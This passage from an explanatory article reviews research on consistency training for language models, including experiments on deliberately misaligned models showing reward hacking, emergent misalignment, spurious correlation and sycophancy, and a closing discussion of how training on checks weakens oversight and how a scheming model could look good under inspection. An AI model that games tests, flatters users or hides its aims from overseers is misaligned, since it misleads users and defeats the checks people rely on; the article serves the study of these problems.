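Some remedies change how the model's own answers determine the reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across reworded versions of a question. Its voting accuracy remained stable on three Qwen models, while accuracy with ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also bases the reward on whether the intermediate reasoning steps support the final answer. Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is divided, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons.

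None of these methods can reliably catch a self-consistent error, which the model repeats in every sample and may well repeat when the question is reworded. Being cautious when votes are divided doesn't help either, because the vote for such an error is nearly unanimous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally tell when a clear majority is wrong without outside information.

Other methods use outside evidence about which answers are correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* weights the votes using the results of an external tool. *TRUER* trains a separate model to correct the rewards, using labelled problems that don't overlap with the target questions. This training focuses on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. TRUER still requires ground truth for some problems, and the correction has to generalize to problems without labels.

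### Experiments on misaligned models

A majority vote can make a factual mistake permanent, and consistency training might do the same to bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested this on 108 deliberately misaligned models. They made them by fine-tuning seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

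- **Reward hacking:** earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the given tests
- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on an irrelevant clue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem

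They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of these train the model on new answers, which may be its most confident answer out of three, the one a separate ranking model prefers, one that stays the same in another format, a revised draft, or an answer with its own score attached. The other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

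The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points. The last row is a control, greedy self-training, in which the model writes one answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable next word, then trains on those answers without scoring or selecting them.

| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
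| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Average of the other five methods | −9.1 | −1.8 | −0.3 | +4.2 |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. ACT reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 runs, and BCT in seven of 20, which could be due to chance. The paper reports 602 runs, but that counts 80 for ACT and BCT together. Its tables list 80 for each, which would make 682.

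The large falls in reward hacking may partly reflect damage to the models, because a model that has lost most of its general ability may be too weak to cheat on a coding test. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The paper reports about 52% for the other five methods, although another of its tables implies a lower figure.

Further training on human feedback seemed to protect against sycophancy. With the five methods that produce new answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by an average of 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. In the instruction-tuned version, the method that used a ranking model reduced sycophancy by 6 points, so the other four must have raised it slightly on average.

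The effect also depended on model size. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected reward hacking to fall, but in the 70-billion-parameter models it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten. The researchers ran each combination of model, fault and method only once at this size, so they treat these results as exploratory.

### Selection and the shift in training data

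Some consistency methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a simple result about when this makes a model worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer is misaligned, given that its score is s:

η(s) = P(misaligned | score = s)

If η never falls as the score rises, selecting the highest-scoring answer can't reduce misalignment and may increase it. Choosing from more answers can only strengthen this effect. If η never rises as the score rises, the reverse is true.

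For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. Suppose also that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned, so a random answer is misaligned 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight, so it is misaligned 57.5% of the time (7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40%). If both groups were 50% misaligned, choosing the highest-scoring answer would not change the misalignment rate.

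The measured curves were mostly close to flat, so selection should have had little effect. In a further test on reward hacking, the researchers varied the number of candidates from one to 16. With one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, two of the three methods reduced reward hacking more than with any larger number, and the third came close to its best result.

The researchers conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the training data. Training the model on its own answers to new prompts, which differ from the examples that produced the fault, can weaken the fault whichever answers the method selects. Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking about as much as several of the full methods did, which supports this explanation.

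Sycophancy needs another explanation, since it barely changed under greedy self-training but rose under four of the five methods that produce new answers. Africa and Mani suggest that selecting or revising the answers contributes to the rise. The evidence is weak because only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control, and most of them also sampled their answers more randomly. The flat curves also count against this explanation for methods that select answers by score.

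They also suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that vary little from answer to answer. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When the researchers compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence, because it compares two models instead of measuring how much one model's answers vary.

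The experiments didn't include scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while pursuing them. The researchers expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed. If they are right about why sycophancy increased, consistency training might strengthen scheming too, but these results don't establish that.

### When the starting behaviour is good

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in the ordinary models that Irpan and colleagues tested. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from their own results to the models' starting points. An ordinary model usually answers honestly when the user hasn't expressed an opinion, so it has a good answer to copy. Africa and Mani's models were highly sycophantic before consistency training, confirming an average of 78% of users' wrong answers.

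This explanation doesn't fully fit their own example. The prompt without the cue asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other version adds the user's wrong answer, 14. The first prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so copying a reply to it should make the model less sycophantic. The loss of general ability may have contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues ensured a good starting point by keeping only examples based on requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when the request was disguised. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Training on them fixes a real fault by extending the refusal to the disguised version.

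Before training, a developer can review a sample of the answers that the model will learn to copy. If 95% are acceptable without the cue and 70% with it, training could improve the answers with the cue. If only 22% are acceptable without the cue, training may spread the fault. The review depends on people recognising bad answers, so it would offer little protection against a scheming model whose answers look good whenever someone inspects them.

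Africa and Mani recommend correcting coherent faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, 489 of 494 runs became less safe, although the average score remained low, rising from 0.003 to 0.113.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Training on a consistency check also makes the check less useful to an overseer. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the overseer asks each question again in different words. The invented figures below show what could happen if training teaches the model to repeat its answers without correcting any mistakes.

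| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 63 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Violation rate | 25% | 3% |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 84% | 72% |

The violation rate has fallen from 25% to 3%, but the model makes as many mistakes as before. Overall, 70% of its answers are right. Among answers that pass the check, that share used to be 84% and is now only 72%. A failed check still proves that something is wrong, but only one in ten wrong answers now fails.

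Consistency training can lower the violation rate either by correcting a model's wrong answers or by teaching it to repeat its mistakes. The check used in training can't distinguish between these outcomes, so the developer should keep some other checks out of training. These should test different relations from the ones used in training, because a model that has learned to repeat its mistakes will also do so on new questions of the same kind. They can also compare the model's answers with a source outside the model, such as a log, another model's answers or a small set of known answers.

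Whether a consistency check catches wrong answers depends on the relation it tests. The model that answered 0 to every science question would pass any paraphrase check. It would also pass a check that doubled the amount of water, because the amount of sucrose should then double, and twice 0 is 0. But it would fail if the overseer also asked for the total mass of the solution, which should be 100 grams more than the mass of the sucrose, because it would answer 0 to both questions.

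A held-out check can lose its value even if it never appears in the training objective. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest violations, its low violation rate may be partly luck. The developer therefore needs one set of checks for choosing between versions and another to use only on the final model. If the final model fails and the developer retrains it, the next version needs a new set of final checks.
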